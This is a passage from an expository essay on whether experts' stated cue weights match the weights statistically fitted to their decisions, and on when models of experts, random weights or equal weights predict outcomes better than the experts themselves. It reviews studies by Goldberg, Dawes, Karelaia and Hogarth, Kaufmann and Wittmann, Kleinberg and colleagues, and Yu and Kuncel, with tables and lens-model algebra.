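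The doctors clearly did better than chance at recognizing their own policies, but surprisingly, they recognized their stated ratings no more easily than weights from a regression. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports this result along with the hidden-cue experiment. If the ratings had come from a clear and lasting idea of how they prescribe, the doctors should have found them easier to recognize. They may have forgotten their ratings after ten months. But those who found their stated policies tended to have policies similar to everybody else's, which would happen if doctors looked for the standard medical answer and some of them had happened to give it at the interview.

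Doctors who recognized their fitted policies were not significantly better at stating them. For the cholesterol drugs, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was 0.68 among doctors who identified their own chart and 0.63 among those who did not. A doctor's ability to recognize her policy on a chart therefore gives a developer little reason to rely on the weights she states.

### Two imperfect measurements

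All of these comparisons treat the fitted policy as the truth and check the stated policy against it. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) objects that researchers are recovering two models, one by statistics and one by interview, and can get either one wrong. A mismatch shows poor self-insight only if both methods can capture the process the judge used. The interview must also ask about whatever influenced the judge and let the judge report everything they know.

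Statistical error in the fitted weights is too small to explain the Plymouth results alone. Across the 13 cues, each doctor's stated ratings and fitted weights for cholesterol drugs correlated at 0.66 on average. By a rough calculation from Harries's figures, a doctor with perfect self-insight would have scored about 0.9, because 130 patients are too few to estimate 13 weights exactly. Random error in the doctors' ratings could explain the rest of the shortfall by itself only if it made up about half of the variation in those ratings.

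The doctors may also not have had a single stable policy to report. Harries fitted weights to their judgments in a second task, where the cues were hidden, and these weights correlated with those from the first task at an average of only 0.58. The change in format may have altered how some doctors judged. Even so, the weights a doctor reported right after the first task matched the fitted weights from that task at least as well as the second task's fitted weights did.

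Numerical ratings may be the wrong way to ask people for their cue weights. In a 1983 study, people described their strategies well enough for others to reproduce their judgments. Harries doubts that numbers are the main obstacle, since some people report their weights accurately on the same scales that others use inaccurately. Asking doctors only to rank the cues would not have improved the Plymouth results much, because the rank correlation for cholesterol drugs was 0.59.

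The number of cues seems to matter more than how people are asked for their weights. In 1975 Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking university faculty and graduate students for their weights, including having them divide 100 points among the cues and compare cues in pairs. The participants judged applications for financial aid on three cues and applications to graduate school on seven.

| | Variance explained by stated weights | Variance explained by fitted weights |
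|---|---|---|
| Three cues | 72 to 76 percent | 79 to 83 percent |
| Seven cues | 49 to 58 percent | 67 to 76 percent |

With three cues, people's stated weights predicted their judgments nearly as well as the fitted weights did, whichever of the seven ways of asking the researchers used. With seven cues, the fitted weights' advantage was much larger.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, criticize how older studies estimated people's weights statistically. A simple regression can miss a preference for a house that is neither too small nor too large. Making a hundred or more judgments in a row is also tiring, and may lead people to take shortcuts they wouldn't normally use. In their own method, people choose among three imaginary houses 14 times. Because each person makes so few choices, the statistical model that estimates their weights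 also uses other people's choices. Participants then report the weights they think they used, which may differ from how important they say each attribute is. People who reported their weights more accurately by some of the method's measures were also happier with their choices, though this is only suggestive evidence that self-knowledge helps people choose well.

A high correlation between stated and fitted weights can also hide a difference that matters to patients. The hypothetical doctor's stated weights of 50, 30 and 20 correlate with her fitted weights of 70, 25 and 5 at more than 0.99. By the usual measure she has almost perfect self-insight, yet the two aids rank Patients A and B in opposite order. Correlation measures whether the weights rise and fall together, not how far apart they are. Her stated weights are more even than her fitted ones, which is also true of many real judges.

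### Homes, movies and Nisbett and Wilson

The pessimistic view of self-insight has an influential source outside the study of cue weights. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with plausible theories about what usually causes such choices, so an outsider with the same theories could explain them just as well.

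The best recent evidence against this conclusion comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In the main three, members of the American public made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real movies, and participants had to watch the trailer of one movie they had chosen. After making their choices, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

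Earlier researchers generally assumed that everyone judges by a weighted sum. Morris and colleagues also considered three shortcuts: using a single attribute, weighting all relevant attributes equally, and noting only which option is better on each attribute. The standard weighted sum was the best fit for only 40 percent of people. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the movie study. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and none guessed higher than 0.80.

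About half of the participants choosing homes, and 15 percent of those choosing movies, used a single attribute. Most of them could name it, which was enough to give a correlation of 1 between the weights they reported and the weights they used. Without these participants, the average correlation fell only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for movies. People were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used. Between 35 and 47 percent identified the full combination correctly, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing.

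To test Nisbett and Wilson's claim about outsiders, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them according to how accurately they inferred that participant's weights. The observers did fairly well, but their correlations averaged 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for movies. The choosers had some knowledge that the observers lacked, which could have come from memories of earlier choices instead of direct awareness of the process, although people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate.

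These findings contradict the older ones less than they seem to. The Plymouth doctors' average correlation of 0.66 lies between the results for movies and homes, though Evans and colleagues described the doctors' insight as fairly low and Morris and colleagues called their own participants' accuracy exceptional. With a correlation of that size, a doctor could still identify the main cue correctly and overrate several others.

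We might also expect doctors to find the task harder than people choosing homes do. Long practice can make a skill automatic, and psychologists who study verbal reports have found that people are least able to describe automatic skills. Doctors have also been taught what ought to matter, so they can give that answer instead of describing their own policy, while people choosing homes usually have no such training to repeat. Finally, someone choosing a home is free to care about only one thing, but a doctor who ignored everything except cholesterol would feel that she was doing her job badly, and might not want to report it even if she knew.

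The home and movie studies may also have made self-knowledge easier than usual. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and showed them every attribute in a table. Making a hundred low-stakes choices in a row may have encouraged participants to use simple rules. Someone who picked every home by its size could report that rule accurately and still use a different one when signing a lease. An aid that copied the reported rule would then choose badly for her.

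### When a stated policy deserves trust

A developer who wants a stated policy to describe an expert's decisions should test it on decisions that neither the expert nor the statistician used to produce the weights. The stated weights of the Bowling Green faculty who assigned salaries failed such a test. If an expert's stated weights predict new decisions about as well as weights fitted to the expert's past decisions, the developer can use the stated weights, which people can read and discuss. The test should include cases where the two policies disagree, since most patients would get similar scores from both.

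Given the triangular pattern from Plymouth, the developer can usually believe an expert who says a cue makes no difference, but should check the cues she rates highly. He could show the doctor pairs of patients who differ only in family history, scattered among other cases so that she doesn't notice the comparison. If her ratings barely change, the 20 percent weight she reported for family history doesn't describe how she judges patients.

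Experts also report their weights better when the list of cues is short and they are asked after judging a set of cases. Asking again a day or two later shows whether the numbers are stable. A colleague who has seen the expert's decisions but not her stated weights can try to guess her fitted weights. If the colleague's guesses are as accurate as the expert's own report, that report may contain little private knowledge. Developers can apply the same checks to a language model's report of its own weights, or to a prompt in which a user has tried to set out his priorities.

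For a value task, a stated policy that fails these tests may still be the right one to copy. If the doctor still wants family history to count for 20 percent, her statement is a decision about future patients. The developer should judge it by whether she stands by it after seeing which patients would gain or lose the drug.

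## When a model of an expert is more accurate than the expert

In a prediction task, a developer can partly settle whether to use the doctor's stated or fitted policy by checking which one better predicts heart attacks. Since the 1960s, researchers have also compared judges with their own fitted policies, and have often found the policy more accurate than the judge, even though it was built entirely from the judge's answers. Dawes called replacing the judge with this policy "bootstrapping", a word statisticians use for an unrelated method of resampling data.

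### Ellipses, patients and graduate students

In a 1961 experiment that Armstrong describes, Yntema and Torgerson taught six people to judge the "worth" of ellipses. Larger, thinner and browner ellipses were worth more, but the rule was not a weighted sum. For 11 days the participants judged all 180 ellipses and learned the right answer after each one. On the twelfth day they judged without feedback, and their judgments correlated with the true worth at 0.84 on average. Weighted sums fitted to those judgments reached 0.89, as did weighted sums based on the weights that participants said they gave to size, shape and color. An aid that copied either the revealed or the stated policy could therefore have been more accurate than the person.

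Goldberg used test results that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, and Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' diagnoses of psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed the two groups differed in the overall pattern of their scores, which a weighted sum should miss.

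Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29, the weighted sum agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologist did, though usually not by much.

| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum for these patients | 0.46 |
| Simple formula developed from diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
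| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Testing a model on the patients used to build it can make it look more accurate than it is. When Goldberg built the models from 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, the models were still more accurate than the psychologists they were based on in 72 percent of comparisons.

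The diagnoses are a weaker part of the evidence. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as uncontaminated, which normally means that the people who made the diagnoses had not seen the test scores. The case for the models is weakest in these three samples. The typical model gained 0.02 and 0.10 in two of them and lost 0.07 in the largest.

Dawes (1971) studied the committee that admitted students to the University of Oregon's PhD program in psychology. As Armstrong recounts, the committee sorted 384 applicants into six categories, from immediate rejection to the offer of a fellowship. It had their grades, admissions test scores, letters of recommendation and work experience, along with an index of the quality of their undergraduate colleges. A regression on this information reproduced the committee's ratings with a correlation of 0.78. The committee admitted nobody from the bottom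 55 percent of the model's ranking, so it could have rejected more than half of the applicants without reading their files. After 19 of the admitted students had been in the program for a year, the model's scores correlated with their success about twice as strongly as the committee's ratings did.

Nineteen students is a very small sample. The comparison also probably favored the model, because the committee had admitted only people it rated highly. Its ratings of the admitted students therefore varied little, which tends to lower correlations. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, list the study with 111 cases and a gain in correlation of only 0.06. But the committee was easy to outperform. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, note that even single variables such as past grades predicted success better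 than the committee, which had more information.

In another 1971 study, Wiggins and Kohen had 98 psychology graduate students forecast the first-year grades of 110 others. All 98 models were more accurate than the students they modeled. Most were also more accurate than both the best forecaster and the students' combined forecasts.

Whether the expert or the model is more accurate can depend on how a researcher prepares the cues. In 1976 Libby reported that bank loan officers were usually better than their models at predicting which of 60 large companies would go bankrupt. The models were more accurate only 23 percent of the time. Goldberg replied that some of the financial figures were severely skewed, which lets a few extreme companies dominate a regression. After he transformed the figures, the models were more accurate 72 percent of the time.

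Armstrong counted eleven comparisons of experts with their models. The models were more accurate in eight, the experts in one, and two were ties. The study in which the experts were more accurate was by far the largest, with 116 interviewers rating 26,197 Israeli conscripts. The interviewers' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records, compared with 0.216 for the models' scores.

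### The break-even point

The lens model equation shows when an expert should lose to her own model. Her achievement is:

rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1−Rₑ²) √(1−Rₛ²)

Her fitted policy always follows itself perfectly, so for the model Rₛ is 1. The second term disappears and the first becomes G Rₑ. Subtracting her achievement from the model's gives:

gain from using the model = G Rₑ (1−Rₛ) − C √(1−Rₑ²) √(1−Rₛ²)

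The first part is what she loses by not following her own weights consistently. The second is what the model loses by leaving out everything in her judgment that a weighted sum of the listed cues can't express. She is more accurate than the model only if the second part is larger, which means:

C > (G Rₑ / √(1−Rₑ²)) × √((1−Rₛ) / (1+Rₛ))

In the earlier example of the doctor's forecasts, G was 0.9, Rₑ 0.6 and Rₛ 0.8, so she is more accurate than her model only if C exceeds about 0.23. With C at zero, her achievement was 0.43 and her model's was 0.54. Suppose she notices which patients get out of breath on the way to her office, and this raises C to 0.3. Her achievement rises to 0.58, so replacing her with the model would make the forecasts worse.

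In the 2007 working paper of their meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth report average values for 259 task environments. G averaged 0.81, Rₑ 0.79 and Rₛ 0.80. A judge with those values would need a C of about 0.35 to be as accurate as the model of their judgments. The average C, which measures skill the model doesn't capture, was 0.05, or one-seventh of that.

That comparison overstates the models' advantage. Many of the experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. The assumption is reasonable for experiments in which researchers generated the outcomes from the listed cues, because judges then have nothing else to notice, but it doesn't hold for a clinic. In the 27 environments with expert judges, C averaged 0.17, which is still below the break-even point, but not far below the value of about 0.23 calculated from the averages for G, Rₑ and Rₛ.

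The break-even point also falls when the cues predict the outcome poorly or when the expert's weights bear little relation to the best ones. In Goldberg's full sample, the break-even point calculated from the averages was about 0.13, compared with a C of 0.08. In the sample where the typical psychologist beat the model by 0.07, G was only 0.24, so following the psychologists' weights more consistently could improve accuracy very little. The break-even point there was about 0.06, and C was 0.19.

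Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined this kind of algebra with evidence about how the terms tend to be related. He concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments "slightly under almost any realistic task conditions". He also thought that people could apply it blindly when the criterion is missing or vague and be confident that their predictions would improve. This is a reasonable bet if the missing outcomes are like those that researchers have measured. But nobody can calculate G or C without a criterion, so a developer can't tell whether his expert is one of the exceptions. The argument also doesn't apply to value judgments, because they have no accuracy to improve.

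### Where the gain is largest

Across all the environments, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average achievement of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for their fitted policies. The gain varied a good deal between kinds of study. (The gains in the table can differ slightly from the differences between the averages, probably because some studies lacked a figure.)

| | Judges | Fitted policies | Gain | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
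| Novices | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Field studies | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Researchers supplied the cue values | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Judges worked out the cue values | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Cues did not overlap | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Cues overlapped a lot | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

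These differences tend to occur together. For example, every field study had more than three cues, at least some of which overlapped. Karelaia and Hogarth used regression to separate the effects. With the other factors held constant, the gain was larger when the outcome was more predictable, the judges were less consistent, or C was smaller. It was also larger when researchers supplied the cue values, when judges had less expertise, or when they had no chance to learn the task.

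Most of these conditions are typical of psychology experiments. The doctor, by contrast, has years of experience, her patients' risk factors tend to occur together, and she has to decide for herself whether a man's chest pain is worth worrying about. For a developer modeling her work, the figures for field studies and experts are better guides than the overall average. Even so, the average gain was positive in every group that Karelaia and Hogarth examined.

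### How much experts gain

Kaufmann and Wittmann wanted evidence closer to real work, so they left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. They kept 35 studies with 52 tasks, 532 experts and 578 novices. The average gain was 0.07, and they count 42 of the 52 tasks in the models' favor. But in their own tables, the gains rounded to two decimals are above zero for 35 tasks, zero for six and below zero for 11.

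| | Average gain | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Novices | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Experts | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |

More than half of the novices' gain comes from two studies, in which students predicted graduate students' grades and runners' marathon times. Novices and experts also mostly did different tasks, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect the tasks. Only one study compared the groups on the same tasks, four kinds of weather forecast, and it found no gain on any of them.

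The evidence suggests that a model of an expert is usually about as accurate as the expert and may be slightly better. Suppose an expert's judgments correlate at 0.49 with the outcome, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data. If judgments and outcomes follow a normal distribution, the expert would rank two random cases correctly about 66 times in 100. A model with a correlation 0.03 higher would do so about 67 times. A hospital might still want the model because it can score thousands of patients overnight, which a doctor can't do, but the hospital shouldn't expect to prevent many more heart attacks.

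Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a much larger gain, 0.23, for a subset of 44 tasks after correcting for flaws such as measurement error. A noisy blood pressure reading or a careless diagnosis lowers every correlation, so uncorrected studies can understate how accurate both people and models are. The corrected values come from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013), which leaves out C because it is generally small, although an expert's advantage over her model depends on it. It also raises G to allow for random error in the judgments. This seems to favor the models too much, because regression has already removed most of the random error from a fitted policy. A hospital would also see a different gain from the corrected one, because it can only measure outcomes imperfectly.

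After correction, Kaufmann and Wittmann report a larger gain for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17), the reverse of their main result, and they call the evidence on expertise inconsistent. But the labels on those two columns seem to be swapped. For education, the same table gives uncorrected gains of 0.15 for experts and 0.04 for novices. Yet the only experts in the education part of the subset were 20 teachers, and the article lists the models' gain over them as 0.04 on both of their tasks. The gains over the two groups of students were 0.17 and 0.07, an average of about 0.15 when weighted by the number of students. With the labels exchanged, the models gain more over novices than over experts in both analyses. The overall figure of 0.23 also exceeds both groups' figures, which would be impossible for an ordinary average. The small uncorrected gain for experts is the safer number to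 plan with.

### What an expert's inconsistency can mean

A model improves most on judges with a low Rₛ. But if the doctor's ratings differ from her weighted sum because she applies a more complicated rule or saw something that isn't in the records, the model may leave out her skill.

Repeating cases, as Hoffman did, shows how much of the gap is random error. Suppose the doctor's Rₛ is 0.8. Her weighted sum then accounts for 64 percent of the variance in her ratings (0.8 squared) and leaves 36 percent unexplained. The developer gives her the same written cases again after she has forgotten them. Armstrong thinks a week is probably long enough for tasks of moderate complexity. If her two sets of ratings correlate at 0.70, about 30 percent of the variance is random, and only 6 percent comes from something steady that the weighted sum misses. If they correlate at 0.95, only 5 percent is random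 and 31 percent is steady. Her Rₛ is 0.8 either way, but a developer should hesitate to replace her with a weighted sum if the correlation is 0.95.

When the written cases contain only the listed cues, any consistent part of the expert's judgments that a weighted sum misses must come from a different kind of rule. A more flexible model might capture it. To look for unrecorded information, the developer can have the expert judge the same patients in person and on paper, as the rheumatologists did. If the two sets of judgments differ by more than her random error would explain, something about the real patients probably influenced her. The developer can then ask what she noticed and try to add it to the list.

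Goldberg thought random error was the main cause. He wrote after ten years of research that a weighted sum could predict many kinds of clinical judgment about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed. If so, the model misses little of the judges' consistent judgment. But the C of 0.17 among Karelaia and Hogarth's experts suggests that what the model misses can still be useful, because pure random error would not correlate with the outcome.

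The part of an expert's judgments that the model doesn't capture may be consistent without reflecting skill. It could be a prejudice, and only comparing it with outcomes would show that it has no predictive value.

Organizations often look at inconsistency between people instead. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend a "noise audit", in which several people judge the same cases independently. In one audit they describe, executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. If each underwriter prices each case only once, the company can't tell how much of a disagreement is a lasting difference in policy and how much would change if the same two people priced the case again next month. It would need them to price the same cases again to find out. The distinction matters because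 a model of one underwriter removes only that underwriter's own fluctuations.

For a prediction task, averaging several people's judgments reduces both kinds of variation. In Goldberg's study, the average rating of all 29 psychologists was more accurate (0.35) than the typical model of a single psychologist (0.31). A model of the average rating was slightly less accurate (0.33) than the average itself, since averaging had already removed much of the random error. But using the average requires all 29 psychologists to judge every patient, and the model saves them that time.

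Modeling only the best psychologist would be better still, but nobody can tell who that is without outcomes. Goldberg found that the psychologists' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. Models of the psychologists whose ratings were closest to the group average were about as good as the group's model, while models of the less typical psychologists were either much better or much worse. The most accurate model was based on the psychologist who ranked third in accuracy.

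### Forecasting for a new population

Developers can use bootstrapping to make forecasts for people or places with no recorded outcomes. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, tested it with 1,440 Americans recruited online. Each participant predicted the average daily high temperature in every month for one city in the United States, one elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and one in the Southern Hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed. Participants received no feedback, but half could look at a model's predictions for a large American city of their choice before they answered.

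The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each participant's 12 predictions for a city and used the points on the curve as new predictions. This lowered the average error by 0.75°F for people working alone and by 0.63°F for those who had seen a model's predictions. The average errors had been 16.1°F and 12.7°F, so the improvement was about 5 percent in both groups. The curves helped most with cities in the Southern Hemisphere and had no clear effect on predictions for American cities.

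Hardy and colleagues used a different kind of bootstrapping from Goldberg's. They smoothed a participant's 12 answers about one city, instead of using answers about some cities to predict others. The smoothing relied on the researchers' own knowledge that temperatures rise and fall gradually through the year. The experiment is good evidence that smoothing removes careless errors, even when the forecasters know little, but smoothing can't correct mistaken beliefs, such as that July is hot in Sydney.

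Access to the model's predictions for an American city helped more, lowering the average error by 3.4°F. For American target cities, though, participants' adjustments made those predictions worse. For the Southern Hemisphere, adjustments by the 10 percent of participants who knew most about climate greatly reduced the error. A hospital in a country without good records might similarly use a heart-attack model from abroad, with local doctors adjusting it only for differences they have good reason to expect, such as different rates of smoking.

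### Models fitted to outcomes

A fitted policy can be more accurate than the expert and still be far less accurate than the best available model. In the lens model equation, the fitted policy's accuracy is G Rₑ, while a model fitted to outcomes can reach Rₑ, so copying the expert loses a share of 1−G. G averaged 0.68 for the experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, which means a loss of about a third of the accuracy available from the cues. That figure somewhat overstates the loss, because a model fitted to outcomes is less accurate on new cases than on the cases it was fitted to.

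Goldberg's figures show the same thing. Replacing the typical psychologist with a model of that psychologist raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.31. A formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others reached 0.44. Goldberg proposed modeling the judge only when outcomes are missing. When outcomes are available, he thought experts should look for new cues and better ways to combine cues, and leave the combining itself to a formula.

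The difference between modeling experts' judgments and modeling outcomes is greatest when experts share a false belief. Armstrong cites a 1984 study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at 0.49 with how suspicious a patient seemed, but suspiciousness had almost no correlation with assaults (−0.03). A model fitted to the predictions would have kept that mistake, while one fitted to the assaults would have dropped the cue. The pathologists who rated Hodgkin's disease were skilled at coding features but not at weighting them, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list a gain of −0.01 from modeling their overall ratings.

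Outcome data can also mislead a model, because the expert's decisions affect which outcomes are observed. A judge deciding on bail can see whether the defendants she releases come back to court, but nobody can observe whether the ones she jails would have. A model fitted only to released defendants could be badly wrong about the rest. If judges release a young man with a long record only when his family comes to court with him, the data will make young men with long records look safer than they are.

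Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of arrests in New York City. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Some judges are more lenient than others, and defendants come before them more or less at random, which allowed a fair comparison. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model pick the riskiest to jail until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. Every defendant the model left free had actually been released, so the outcomes were known.

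In one policy simulation, a model trained on outcomes could have reduced crime (mainly failure to appear) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions. It did better than the judges, as Goldberg would have expected, but not as well as the model trained on outcomes. They concluded that other influences on the judges, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, mostly added error rather than useful private information.

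This is strong evidence against copying bail judges when the aim is to predict who will return to court. A model fitted to outcomes can rank defendants by risk, but someone still has to choose the cut-off, which means deciding how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed hearing.

When there are plenty of reliable outcomes for the kind of people the aid will assess, fitting a model to those outcomes is thus better than copying an expert's predictions. The developer of the doctor's aid may not have enough outcomes, because they take ten years to collect and a new clinic may have seen only a few heart attacks. The drug also changes the outcome. If doctors give it to the patients with the worst cholesterol and it works, a regression that doesn't account for the drug will underestimate the danger of high cholesterol. In such a clinic, the doctor's fitted policy is a sensible starting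 point if she has had some chance to learn what predicts heart attacks. Armstrong advises recalibrating such a model as outcomes come in, so the developer should record them from the first day, including those of patients who didn't get the drug.

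## Whether that accuracy shows the expert's weights are right

When the doctor's fitted policy forecasts heart attacks better than she does, the reason may be that she had the right weights but applied them badly. Dawes drew this conclusion about the Oregon admissions committee in 1971, arguing that people may weigh aptitude, past performance and motivation correctly, yet let a headache or a run of strong applicants affect their ratings. If he was right, developers would have good reason to copy an expert's weights, and perhaps to trust them in value tasks, where nobody can check them.

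An expert's model can be more accurate than she is even if her weights are poor. According to the lens model equation, if she has no skill beyond a weighted sum (C = 0), this happens whenever G is above zero and she is less than perfectly consistent. The doctor in the earlier example had good weights (G = 0.9), and her model raised the correlation with heart attacks from 0.43 to 0.54. If her weights had been poor (G = 0.3), her model would still have raised it from 0.14 to 0.18. The proportional gain is the same, so the model's greater accuracy shows only that her weights are better than useless. To find out whether they are good, a researcher has to compare the model with other weighted sums.

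### Weights drawn at random

Dawes made that comparison in 1972. A research assistant first set the sign of each cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome. For each dataset, a computer then drew 10,000 sets of weights with random sizes and applied each set to every case. Afterward, Dawes wrote that his earlier explanation had been wrong. He published the results with Bernard Corrigan in 1974. The table gives average correlations with the outcome, taken from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* and Dawes's first report.

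| | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, Illinois forecasters | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, Oregon forecasters | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
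| Worth of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights were at least as accurate as the judges in every row. They were about as accurate as the models of the judges, doing better in three rows and worse in two. Equal weights were more accurate than the models of the judges in every row. The faculty ratings are the weakest evidence, because the figure for the judges comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

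Equal weights must do better than random ones on average, because averaging all the random sets gives equal weights, and an average of several imperfect forecasts correlates with the outcome more strongly than the typical forecast does alone. For example, if three uncorrelated cues each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome, their sum correlates at 0.9/√3, or 0.52. The cues have to be on a common scale first, because adding a test score in the hundreds to a grade average between 3 and 4 would in effect ignore the grades.

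Even a single cue can predict more accurately than experts or models of their judgment. In Libby's study, loan officers correctly classified an average of 74 percent of companies as solvent or heading for bankruptcy, and the untransformed models of their judgment averaged 72 percent. Classifying the companies by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was 80 percent accurate.

### Seventy-nine assessors and 847 candidates

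Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested professional hiring assessments in a similar way. An international consulting firm supplied records of 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company (231 candidates) and a food retailer (two groups of 195 and 421). The firm's assessors, psychologists with doctoral-level training, used interviews, group discussions, personality and ability tests, and an exercise in handling a manager's paperwork. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, including communication, leadership and motivation, then combined these ratings in their heads into an overall rating. The study measured accuracy against supervisors' ratings of job performance.

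Yu and Kuncel compared the psychologists with two random weighting methods, simulating each 10,000 times. The first method drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5 and used the same weights for every candidate. The second drew new weights for each candidate, so one person's score might depend mainly on leadership and the next person's mainly on motivation.

| Correlation with job performance | Financial company (231) | Retailer (195) | Retailer (421) |
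|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate, average | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for all candidates, average | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best weights for these candidates | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At the retailer, all 10,000 fixed sets of random weights were more accurate than the psychologists in both groups. The psychologists' accuracy was within the range produced by the weights that changed with each candidate, which beat them in 8 percent of runs in the smaller group and 22 percent in the larger. (The 8 percent is puzzling, because those weights had an average accuracy of 0.16, the same as the psychologists, and should have beaten them about half the time.) At the financial company, the psychologists were more accurate than the changing weights, but 77 percent of the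 fixed sets beat them.

This is strong evidence that the firm combined its ratings badly, but not that each psychologist was inconsistent. The 79 assessors (a few may be the same person counted twice) saw only about 8 to 14 candidates each, too few for Yu and Kuncel to measure each assessor's accuracy. If one psychologist always gave leadership the most weight and another always gave motivation the most, their pooled ratings would look inconsistent even though each followed a steady policy.

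The psychologists may also have known things about the candidates that the seven ratings left out, but any such knowledge did not raise their accuracy above that of equal weights. A defender of expert judgment would expect it to help, particularly when an expert notices a rare fact that should override a formula. Meehl's example was a man whose broken leg will keep him from going to the movies tonight, whatever the formula predicts. Yu and Kuncel reply that such facts are rare by definition and that people think they see them more often than they do.

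The 2020 study did not include models of the psychologists. The same researchers added them in *Testing the value of expert insight* (2022), which examined whether assessors tailor their judgments to the hiring organization, as many say they do. The researchers found no evidence that the average assessor did this in a way that improved predictions. Models of the experts were more accurate than the experts in every organization, even though the models used the experts' weights, which did not match the best weights for any organization.

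### Why different weights can give similar scores

Suppose two aids score patients on two cues, both standardized to have a standard deviation of 1. One aid gives the first cue a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the other aid does the reverse. If the cues have a correlation of ρ, the covariance of the two scores is 0.32 + 0.68ρ, and each score has a variance of 0.68 + 0.32ρ. The correlation between the scores is therefore:

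(0.32 + 0.68ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ)

| Correlation between the cues (ρ) | Correlation between the two aids' scores |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.47 |
| −0.5 | −0.04 |
| −0.9 | −0.74 |

When patients with high cholesterol also tend to have high blood pressure, both aids rank much the same people near the top. When patients who are high on one measure are usually low on the other, the aids can produce nearly opposite rankings.

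These two aids differ more than most experts do. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives a formula for the correlation between the scores that any two pairs of weights produce. If one of two uncorrelated cues deserves three times the weight of the other, equally weighted scores still correlate at 0.89 with correctly weighted ones. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, found similar results for longer lists, using weights that follow the rank order of the cues, such as 3, 2 and 1. With two to ten uncorrelated cues, these scores correlated with equally weighted scores at about 0.89 or more.

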